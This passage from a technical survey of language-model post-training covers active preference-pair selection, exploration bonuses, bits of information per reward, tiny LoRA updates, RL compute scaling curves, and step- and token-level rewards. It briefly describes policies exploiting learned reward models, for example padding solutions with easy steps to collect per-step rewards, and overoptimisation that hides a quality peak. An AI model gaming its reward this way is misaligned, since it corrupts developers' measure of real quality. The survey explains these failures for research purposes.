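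The formula also assumes that every method's win rate keeps climbing towards 100%. The plateaus that Hou and colleagues found and the overoptimisation curves that Gao and colleagues reported make this doubtful. If offline RLHF levels off below the new algorithm's win rate, no number of offline comparisons will match it, and the ratio becomes infinite. That would reveal a weakness of offline training, but it wouldn't mean that the new algorithm learns 1,000 times as much from each judgement.

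### Earlier measurements

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a tenfold gain in a simpler setting. It kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model, which then picked the best of 100 responses. A larger model again simulated the raters. The best selection rule, double Thompson sampling, needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the level that passive sampling reached with 30,000. The rule takes the response that a randomly chosen member of the ensemble scores highest, then keeps drawing members until one scores a different response highest. Raters therefore mostly compare responses that each have some chance of being the best.

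The 2026 algorithm's rule, choosing the pair with the greatest variance, did very well early in this experiment but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses comparisons to reduce uncertainty that doesn't matter for finding the best response, such as uncertainty about the exact score of an answer already known to be poor. The problem may be milder when the policy improves during training, because fewer of its responses are poor. The 2026 experiments did not include double Thompson sampling, so they don't show which rule is better.

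*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines the two rules. The first response is the one that a random ensemble member scores highest, and the second is the one whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. On summaries of Reddit posts, with policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model as the rater, this method needed one-half to one-fifth as many comparisons as passive online DPO.

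Liu and colleagues also found that the best rule depends on who provides the feedback. A form of double Thompson sampling produced the best responses during collection, so it suits users of a live product, who should see two good responses. The combined rule led to the best final policy when the feedback came from paid raters, who can look at a bad response without harm.

Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier work on active exploration achieved two- to fivefold gains, and their review includes methods by Das and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues. ActiveDPO, from 2026, updates the policy directly, without a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues tried updates of this general kind, which improved somewhat on offline RLHF but performed far worse than their own algorithm. These multiples are not a sound basis for ranking the methods, because Liu and colleagues measured their gain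 against passive online training, which is harder to beat than the offline baseline behind the 2026 figure.

### An exploration bonus

All these methods choose among responses that the policy generated. If a good response has a probability of one in a million, it will almost never be among the 16 candidates.

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) construct a problem with only two possible responses, in which the starting model rarely produces the better one. They prove that online DPO with a KL penalty of strength β can stay at least 1/8 below the best possible value of the objective for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and about 36 billion at β = 0.005.

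Their algorithm, XPO, encourages the policy to write responses that the starting model neglects. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the starting model writes another, ỹ. After the comparison, the new policy is the one that minimises

α Σ log π(ỹ | x) − Σ log σ( β log[π(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x)] )

with both sums running over all rounds so far. The sum containing σ is the ordinary DPO loss, and the term with α is the exploration bonus. Minimising the bonus term lowers the probability of responses that the starting model typically writes, and because probabilities add up to 1, other responses become more likely.

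The bonus applies a standard reinforcement learning principle, optimism in the face of uncertainty, by treating untested responses as being as good as the data allow. Trying them improves the policy if they turn out to be good; if not, they lose comparisons and the DPO term pushes their probability back down. In DPO, β log[π/π_ref] represents a response's reward relative to the best value achievable on that prompt, so lowering it for familiar responses amounts to assuming that something better exists.

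Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to get within Δ of the best policy grows roughly as C · log|Π|/Δ². |Π| is the number of policies considered, and C is smaller when some single distribution of responses covers all of them well. The bound does not depend on the starting model's coverage, but its full form includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The guarantee also assumes that a developer can minimize the loss exactly, and this kind of exploration has proven computational limits.

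In practice, XPO's gains have been small. After three rounds of data collection with another model as the rater, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 when trained the same way without the bonus. On a second chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so these differences could be due to chance. When Liu and colleagues reran XPO on their summarisation task, it helped slightly at 1 billion parameters but not at larger sizes.

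### Conflicting results from 2026

In some recent experiments, random pairs worked as well as carefully chosen ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active preference learning (APL), a method for choosing pairs, on policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with reward models and versions of GPT-5 as judges. APL had no consistent advantage over random selection, and it made each cycle about 20 times slower. It did help with Gemma-2B, where training on random pairs sometimes badly damaged the model's general abilities and APL largely prevented this. Liu and colleagues had already found that APL saved many comparisons at 1 billion parameters but almost none at 6.9 billion.

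This doesn't refute the case for ensembles, because APL doesn't measure uncertainty about preferences. It first picks the prompts on which the policy's output is most varied. A request for a poem will always rank high on that measure, however well the reward model can judge poems. APL then picks the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward, which are the pairs the policy already separates most clearly.

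In a larger comparison, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs worked less well than choosing pairs at random. The study had 30 open models answer about 60,000 prompts, used a language model as the judge, and tested nine selection rules by training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each resulting dataset. Random pairs raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.6 points, while pairs with the greatest uncertainty raised it by only 1.6 points and double Thompson sampling by 2.3. Two new rules that select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality raised it by 12.0 and 12.7 points, and 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs improved the model more than 60,000 random ones.

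This is probably because DPO trains directly on the pair that the judge labels. When both responses are good, DPO still lowers the probability of one, and the label is more likely to be wrong. But reward models trained on the most uncertain pairs did at least as well on a benchmark as those trained on random pairs.

Theory also gives a reason to fit reward models to closely matched pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the information one comparison provides about the size of a reward difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a rater prefers the first response. An evenly matched pair therefore provides about five times as much information as a pair on which 95% of raters agree. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds its selection method around near-ties for this reason.

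Asghari and colleagues' algorithm largely avoids the conflict by training the reward model and the policy on different pairs. Raters compare the most uncertain pairs, and their choices train the reward model. Three-quarters of the pairs used to train the policy are pairs that the reward model scores far apart, which people don't have to label. This may be why choosing pairs by uncertainty worked in their experiment but failed with DPO.

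In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, the highest DPO score, a gain of 13.7 points, came from always treating the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, a rule that needs no judgements. A single chat benchmark accounts for much of the rule's lead, and the same pairs produced the worst of the nine reward models. Still, the result suggests that on common tasks, some of the benefit of preference data comes from the strong models that write the responses.

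### Human raters

There seems to be no published replication of the 2026 tenfold result, and no test of the algorithm with human raters. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that queries selected only for informativeness can be hard for people to answer. Suppose that on the selected pairs the simulator picks the better response 73% of the time and real raters do so only 60% of the time. Each comparison would then carry about 0.03 bits instead of 0.16, which would reduce a tenfold gain to less than twofold.

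Another obstacle is that each model update has to wait for the raters. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 requires 313 updates, which would take ten months at one batch a day. A contract like the one Lambert describes, with one delivery a week for six weeks, allows only six updates. A chatbot's millions of users could make 64 choices in seconds, but both responses would have to be good enough to show to customers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, choosing pairs purely by uncertainty produced the worst responses during collection.

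## How much a model can learn from one score per response

Checking answers with a program removes the wait for human raters, but the model still gets only one score per response, even though a response may be thousands of tokens long. Pretraining and SFT correct the model's prediction at every token. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to provide very few bits of information for the amount of text generated, yet it can change a model's behaviour dramatically within a few hundred updates. This is possible because a capable starting model may need only a small change.

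### Bits from a pass or a fail

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and gets a score of pass or fail. The model wrote the response itself, so the score is the only information that comes from outside. On average it carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at p = 50%. If the problem has a single correct answer and the developer shows it to the model, as in SFT, the model receives −log₂ p bits, a measure of how unexpected the answer was.

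| Pass rate | Bits from a pass/fail score | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

At a pass rate of 1%, the answer carries 82 times as much information as the score does on average. A pass carries 6.6 bits, the same as the answer, but there are 99 failures for each pass, and a failure carries only 0.014 bits. At pass rates above 50%, the score carries more information on average than the answer.

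A weak model needs a lot of training to reach the pass rates in this table where each score carries more information. Scaling laws for pretraining suggest that each tenfold increase in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of computation. If so, going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes four times that amount, and each score carries less than half a bit throughout. Low pass rates also make training erratic, because most batches contain few or no passes and an occasional pass produces a large update.

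Developers can avoid the worst of this by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time and moving to harder ones as it improves. Self-play in games such as Go does this automatically, since a player matched against an equal wins about half its games.

### Bits per token

In the essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares how much information a model can gain per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the most a model can gain from each token is about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Knowing how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, when the model can predict most tokens fairly well from context, about 3 bits remain. As a rough check, Ord notes that GPT-4 had about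 10¹² parameters and trained on about 10¹³ tokens, so its parameters had room for about 3 bits per token.

For reinforcement learning, Ord uses the example of DeepSeek-R1. Its first version wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version wrote 23,000. A pass/fail reward therefore gives less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens, which is less than one 30,000th of the pretraining figure. If an AI agent writes a million tokens to complete a long task, the reward gives less than 1 bit for all of them.

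The hypothetical job described earlier, with 80,000 responses of 500 tokens each, can get more information per token because its responses are shorter. A pass/fail reward would give it at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. Pretraining on the same 40 million tokens would give about 15 megabytes.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may not learn everything available from either method. He notes that partial credit could raise the information per response, though probably by only a few useful bits, and that methods that score individual steps or tokens aim to raise it further. He adds that some bits are more useful than others. Whether a solution worked is nearly always worth knowing, while much internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is worth very little.

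Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information makes models narrower. In this view, reinforcement learning can push a model very far on the tasks it trains on, but the model picks up fewer unplanned abilities than it would from pretraining on every subject people write about. Some evidence from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) fits this view. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, they trained models on mathematics problems and found steady gains on other mathematics tests, but the same models improved only marginally on code and science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles.

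The narrow choice of training problems could explain this just as well. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions, which provide far more bits of information per response than a score does. The model got worse in every other domain they tested. Qwen3 got better at some tasks and worse at others after the same training.

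### How small the update can be

If reinforcement learning provides so little information, a model shouldn't need many parameters to store it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can test this. It freezes each of the model's weight matrices W, adds a product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. The rank is the number of columns in B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 1 means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

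Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared training LoRA adapters of various ranks with training all the weights. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind after a certain number of steps, as if they had run out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full training. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B because Qwen models were pretrained on mathematics data that would make it harder to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *Tina* also used LoRA to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with results competitive with other reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning from the same base, at a small fraction of the cost.

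Thinking Machines Lab had expected this from the bit count. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, so the scores provided at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without SFT, learned from 5.3 million responses, so its rewards provided at most 5.3 million bits. But these experiments don't test the limit very closely, because a rank-1 adapter can store many times more information than the scores could supply.

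Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W and describe its strongest directions. The P matrices are random and fixed, and training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share. Each trained number adjusts many weights together in a preset pattern.

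Reinforcement learning with 13 trained parameters brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, while supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance as reinforcement learning.

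The size of the gain on GSM8K is unclear. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in the text, but a results table lists it as 88.2% and gives 76% for a smaller model. The gain from training 13 numbers is therefore either 15 points or less than 4. The average over six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder than GSM8K, is better evidence. It rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2 with all 7.6 billion parameters trained, so training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the full gain.

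Morris and colleagues think reinforcement learning needs less capacity because the reward separates useful features of a response from irrelevant ones. Across many samples, features that lead to correct answers correlate with high rewards, and the rest average out. Supervised fine-tuning on a worked solution doesn't separate the reasoning from the phrasing, so the model has to store both. The worked solutions came from outside the model, and Morris and colleagues mention that the result might change if the model were trained on its own outputs.

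### Why a few bits can be enough

Some researchers reply to the information argument by pointing out how fast reinforcement learning works in practice. It can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect scores in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and it sometimes brings large gains within ten, whereas pretraining accomplishes almost nothing in that many. These researchers argue that a score's few bits matter because they concern success at the task, which is what the developer wants, while most of the bits in ordinary text concern details irrelevant to the task, such as which of two synonyms comes next.

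They also argue that if only bits per token mattered, SFT on the model's own successful responses should easily beat the policy gradient, but it usually does worse. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the policy gradient also learns from the failures.

The speed of reinforcement learning is less surprising when we count responses instead of updates. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts at every step, so ten steps use 81,920 responses and can provide up to 81,920 bits, one per response. The 13 numbers in Morris and colleagues' smallest successful update take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Ten steps can therefore provide almost 400 times as much information as that update can hold.

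The amount of information needed to change a model's behavior depends on the starting model. Suppose training removes all of a model's wrong answers to a prompt and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. If the starting model's pass rate on that prompt is p, the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting model is −log₂ p bits on that prompt. This is 1 bit for a model that already succeeds half the time, 6.6 bits at a pass rate of 1%, and about 20 bits at a pass rate of one in a million.

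The required change grows slowly as the starting model gets worse, but the information in each score shrinks almost in proportion to the pass rate. Dividing the required change by the information per score gives a rough number of responses needed per prompt, which is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 82 at 1%, and about 930,000 at one in a million. The last figure is plausible because a model that succeeds once in a million attempts needs about a million attempts to find a success.

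A model doesn't have to learn each prompt separately. A 208-bit update comes to less than 0.03 bits for each of GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, which is far too little to store the answers, so the update must encode something that helps with many problems at once. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

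This explanation assumes that the starting model already has the necessary skills, and the experiments support that assumption. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best performance, and the smallest updates improved only the larger models. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make the required change even smaller. An update of 208 bits could hardly teach English or arithmetic to a model with random weights. An agent trained from scratch with reinforcement learning has to learn everything from the reward, which helps explain why the early Atari agents needed hundreds of millions of frames.

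All of this evidence comes from mathematics. A reward model's graded scores can carry more than 1 bit each, and a ranking of 16 responses can carry up to 44 bits. But these scores and rankings add no information beyond what the human comparisons contain. In the earlier example, 10,000 comparisons contained at most 1,600 bits. If preference training works like the mathematics experiments, 1,600 bits could be plenty to teach the model a habit it can easily adopt, such as a different tone, but would not be enough to specify people's preferences on thousands of unrelated questions.

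### Training longer or thinking longer

A second essay, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (late 2025), compares how much performance improves with more compute for reinforcement learning and for inference. Inference compute is what a finished model uses to answer, and most of it goes into writing out long chains of reasoning. Ord estimates that increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold improves performance about as much as increasing inference compute 100-fold.

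The estimate comes mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot scores on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, against the logarithm of training compute and of inference compute. A roughly 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, the same gain takes about twice as many factors of ten in compute. As a check, Ord used a later OpenAI chart on which a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, spanning o1 and its successor o3, raised the score from 26% to 88%.

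Ord then combines this with earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in pretraining, about the difference between successive GPT models up to GPT-4, improves performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference. He concludes that achieving the same improvement through reinforcement learning would take about a million times more compute.

Early increases in reinforcement learning compute were nevertheless cheap because companies started with so little. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total training bill by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord expected cheap scaling to produce perhaps one or two more jumps and then end. The large improvements in models since then don't settle whether he was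 right, because the leading companies rarely publish how much of a gain comes from more reinforcement learning compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* criticised the estimate in February 2026. Epoch AI agreed that spending more on inference often brings larger gains than spending more on training, at least for tasks a model can already solve. But it considered the 10,000-fold figure weak because the figure comes from the slopes of a few points on charts that leave out important details. Slopes also depend on the algorithm, and a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much smaller scales than o1. OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI also estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5 to 10 times a year, so heavy use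 of inference may not stay expensive for long.

Part of the low slope could come from longer responses, since models tend to write more as this kind of training goes on. If response length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many updates. A score that rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates would then rise half as fast with the logarithm of compute. If inference and additional updates are otherwise equally effective, this would account for the whole difference Ord found, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast o1's responses grew.

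In an earlier comparison of two Anthropic models, Ord found that reinforcement learning had enabled the newer one to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. So the 10,000-to-100 ratio also doesn't mean that a developer could skip reinforcement learning and let the model think for longer instead.

### Measured scaling curves

Researchers outside the companies' product teams have since measured such curves directly. The largest study, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They describe the pass rate R on unseen problems of the same kind after compute C by

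R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute increases. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steeply it improves. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted its progress up to 100,000 hours.

With B = 2, about the value they found for their best recipe in shorter runs, a model goes from 20% to 80% of its possible gain when compute increases fourfold. Another doubling brings it to 94%, and further training adds little. Ord's estimate is a far larger increase, 10,000-fold, but it is based on the absolute scores of much larger models rather than the share of the gain available to a small one. Still, the two figures suggest that reinforcement learning does not improve models at a single rate as compute increases.

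Khatri and colleagues found that the training recipe can change a model's performance ceiling as well as how fast it learns. In one test, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, though this made little difference once they had made their other improvements. Larger batches and longer responses slowed early progress but led to higher final scores, so a short trial can make the worse method look better. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

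Tan and colleagues studied the effect of model size across seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted the share L of test problems that a model got wrong by

log L = −k(N) · log X + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

where X is either the compute or the number of training samples, and N the number of parameters. Larger models have a larger k and so learn more from the same data, but k levels off towards K_max, with most of the increase coming before 32 billion parameters. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models well. With a fixed amount of compute, the 32-billion-parameter model at first did better than the 72-billion-parameter one, because its updates cost less and it could make more of them.

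Tan and colleagues kept the total number of training samples constant and found that repeating each problem up to 25 times did not significantly hurt performance, although 100 repetitions caused overfitting. This is consistent with counting bits of information, because the model writes new responses each time and the program scores each one.

The curves are less reliable as long-range forecasts. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against log compute to the first 200 steps of two runs. Both fitted extremely well, so they continued training until compute had nearly doubled. The model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while the model trained on mathematics and code began to level off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions held up well for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. A straight line fitted to the early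 part of a run therefore gives little indication of where the gains will stop.

How much a model gains from more reinforcement learning also depends on its pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games and fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations. They then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct. Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

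From these results, Shen and colleagues estimated how to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget was small, nearly all of it was better used for pretraining, because extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weak pretrained model. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. They found the same link between pretraining and later gains in a 1-billion-parameter language model, which they trained on mathematics from 14 checkpoints taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. The best division may be quite different for a much larger model.

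None of these curves comes from training on human preferences. In that kind of training, overoptimisation could make reward keep rising smoothly with compute after the quality of the responses has peaked, so the curve would not show the peak.

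## Feedback on steps, tokens and mistakes

Besides carrying little information, a single score doesn't tell a model which part of its response was good or bad. This is the credit-assignment problem. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the policy gradient for a response with advantage A is a sum over tokens:

A · ∇log π(y | x) = Σₜ A · ∇log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

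GRPO uses the same advantage, A, for every token in a solution. If a 500-token solution goes wrong at token 400, training penalizes the 399 correct tokens before it with the same weight as the mistake. If another solution contains two errors that cancel out and so reaches the right answer, training reinforces both errors.

Over many samples, most of this misplaced credit averages out, but the irrelevant tokens add noise. If each adds about the same amount of independent noise, a response ten times as long needs roughly ten times as many samples for an equally clear signal about one decisive token. PPO's value model should help, but it has to learn its token-by-token predictions from the same final scores. The alternative is to give each sentence, step or token its own advantage Aₜ, which requires extra information from people, programs or another model.

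### Marking the bad passages

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue web text without toxic language, with a widely used toxicity classifier as the reward model. One version gave a single reward at the end of the text, and the other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score before the sentence minus the score after it. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant, so both versions favour the same texts and differ only in when the reward arrives.

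The most toxic of four continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.19 before training, 0.13 after training with one reward per text, and 0.08 after training with a reward for each sentence. Sentence rewards also reduced toxicity in fewer updates and kept the text more fluent, but they required one classifier call per sentence. However, the texts were at most 48 tokens long, and the same classifier supplied the rewards and graded the results.

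Wu and colleagues' second experiment used human feedback on answers to factual questions. Workers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences that the source passages didn't support, and missing information. A separate reward model learned to detect each kind of error. Marking up one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four answers, while writing a good answer took 15.

The narrower judgements were easier to learn. With 2,800 annotated examples, the reward model for completeness matched workers' judgements on 70.9% of pairs, while a reward model for overall preference matched them on 57.2%. Training on the marked errors also produced fewer errors of every kind than training on overall preferences. But when workers compared whole answers to 200 questions, they preferred the policy trained on marked errors in 61 cases (30.5%) and the other policy in 49 (24.5%), with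 ties in the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance.

One reason may be that when people mark errors, the developer has to decide how much each error matters, whereas people who compare whole answers make that judgment themselves. Complete answers tend to include some irrelevant material, and halving the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made the average answer almost 50% longer.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) avoided the weights by turning marked passages into ordinary preference pairs. Annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and gave reasons. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version counted as better than the one before. Annotating two responses took 455 seconds on average, compared with 419 for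 choosing between them, and produced about ten pairs instead of one.

Human judges' ratings imply that the resulting model would beat one trained on ordinary choices about 73% of the time. The study had only 277 annotated responses, and the 95% confidence interval is 51% to 81%. Training on just one pair per response, the original and the final rewrite, gave almost the same rating, so the extra pairs contributed little. Most of the benefit seems to come from the rewrites, so the method depends on a starting model that can act on criticism.

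A model can also write the critiques. *Text2Grad* (2025) converts written critiques into rewards for the phrases they refer to. On a summarisation dataset, critiques from a model worked better than human feedback converted in the same way.

### Scoring each step of a solution

In mathematics, the natural unit for feedback is a step. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the result. *LeanPRM* (2026) recounts that Lightman and colleagues scaled up process reward models in 2023 with PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 step labels from human annotators. Their reward model was clearly better at picking correct solutions out of many samples than one trained on final answers, but they did not use it to train a policy by reinforcement learning.

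Later work tried to do without the annotators. Math-Shepherd judges a step by sampling continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. At eight continuations per step, labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations. LeanPRM takes its labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and uses them to train a model that reads ordinary mathematical prose.

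*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model with only a right-or-wrong label for each whole solution. The model checks the steps one by one, then judges the result, and is rewarded only if that final judgement is correct. Careful checking makes correct judgements more likely, so training reinforces it. Trained on 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions. This was higher than the scores of every other trained process reward model in the comparison and of Claude Opus 4.7 used as a judge.

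A good step checker may still be of little use for training a policy. DeepSeek's researchers tried process rewards while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct, since labels from models might be poor and labels from people don't scale. A policy also learns to exploit a learned reward model, which then needs retraining. Process reward models did help to choose among finished responses, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was too small to justify the added computation. The researchers add that their failure doesn't prove the method can't work.

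The newer labelling methods make steps easier to judge, but they don't stop a policy from exploiting the judgements. If every correct step earns a point, a policy can earn more by adding easy steps. Rewarding each step by the change in the predicted chance of success prevents this, because the total reward then depends only on where the solution starts and ends. Wu and colleagues' toxicity rewards have the same property. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) lists several methods for language models that reward steps by predicted success, and notes that they rely on sampling many continuations from each point.

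*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared two rewards for training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with GRPO. Accuracy reached 53.8% with a reward for the correct final answer and 63.7% with a reward for the share of steps that matched a reference solution. This seems to favour process rewards, but it doesn't really test credit assignment, because the share is still one number per response and GRPO applies it to every token. The second reward gave the model partial credit based on worked solutions, which contain more information than the answers alone.

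Its reasoning also got worse by the paper's own measurements, contrary to the abstract. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% after training on final answers, and its solutions contained more unnecessary steps.

### A teacher that scores every token

A model that already does the task well can score every token cheaply. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, and a stronger teacher calculates how probable it would have found each of the student's tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, trains the student to minimise the reverse KL divergence at each token:

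KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher) = E[log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Each token's advantage is therefore Aₜ = log π_teacher − log π_student. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 90%, the advantage is +0.6. This is the KL penalty of ordinary RLHF, with the teacher replacing the starting model and no other reward.

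In one of the lab's examples, the student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning get the largest penalties. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it is predictable from the preceding text.

The teacher can score a response in a single pass, which takes much less compute than generating text, and it can also score unfinished responses. The student also learns to recover from its own mistakes. If it only imitated the teacher's finished responses, it would never be trained on the situations its mistakes lead to.

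The lab reports that on-policy distillation can take 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning. To measure this, it trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Shorter responses and smaller batches account for the rest of the reduction.

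That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which here was the entire reinforcement learning run. A developer who trained both teacher and student would use 101% to 102% of the compute needed for reinforcement learning alone. Training from a teacher saves compute only when the teacher already exists or serves several students. With ten students per teacher, each student would take 11% to 12% of the compute of a reinforcement learning run, an eight- to ninefold reduction. The experiment shows that copying a good strategy takes far less compute than finding it, and Thinking Machines Lab likewise concludes that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to search.

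Many developers do have a teacher model available. Qwen's developers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from the same starting point to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours. The recent systems that merge specialist models into one also use on-policy distillation.

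On-policy distillation also lets a model learn a lot from each prompt. Thinking Machines Lab trained the base model on 5,120 sampled responses to a single mathematics problem, and the model roughly matched its teacher on AIME. The model can learn the teacher's general way of working from its probabilities, as well as the answer to the problem.

The method still depends on the starting model, because the teacher can score only what the student writes. For its main mathematics run, the lab first fine-tuned the student on 400,000 prompts with responses from another strong model. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that developers also need the teacher's token probabilities, not just a finished text. The token scores can be brittle on long tasks, according to research summarised in the blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026).

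Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. But the student also learns the teacher's faults.

### Turning criticism into token scores

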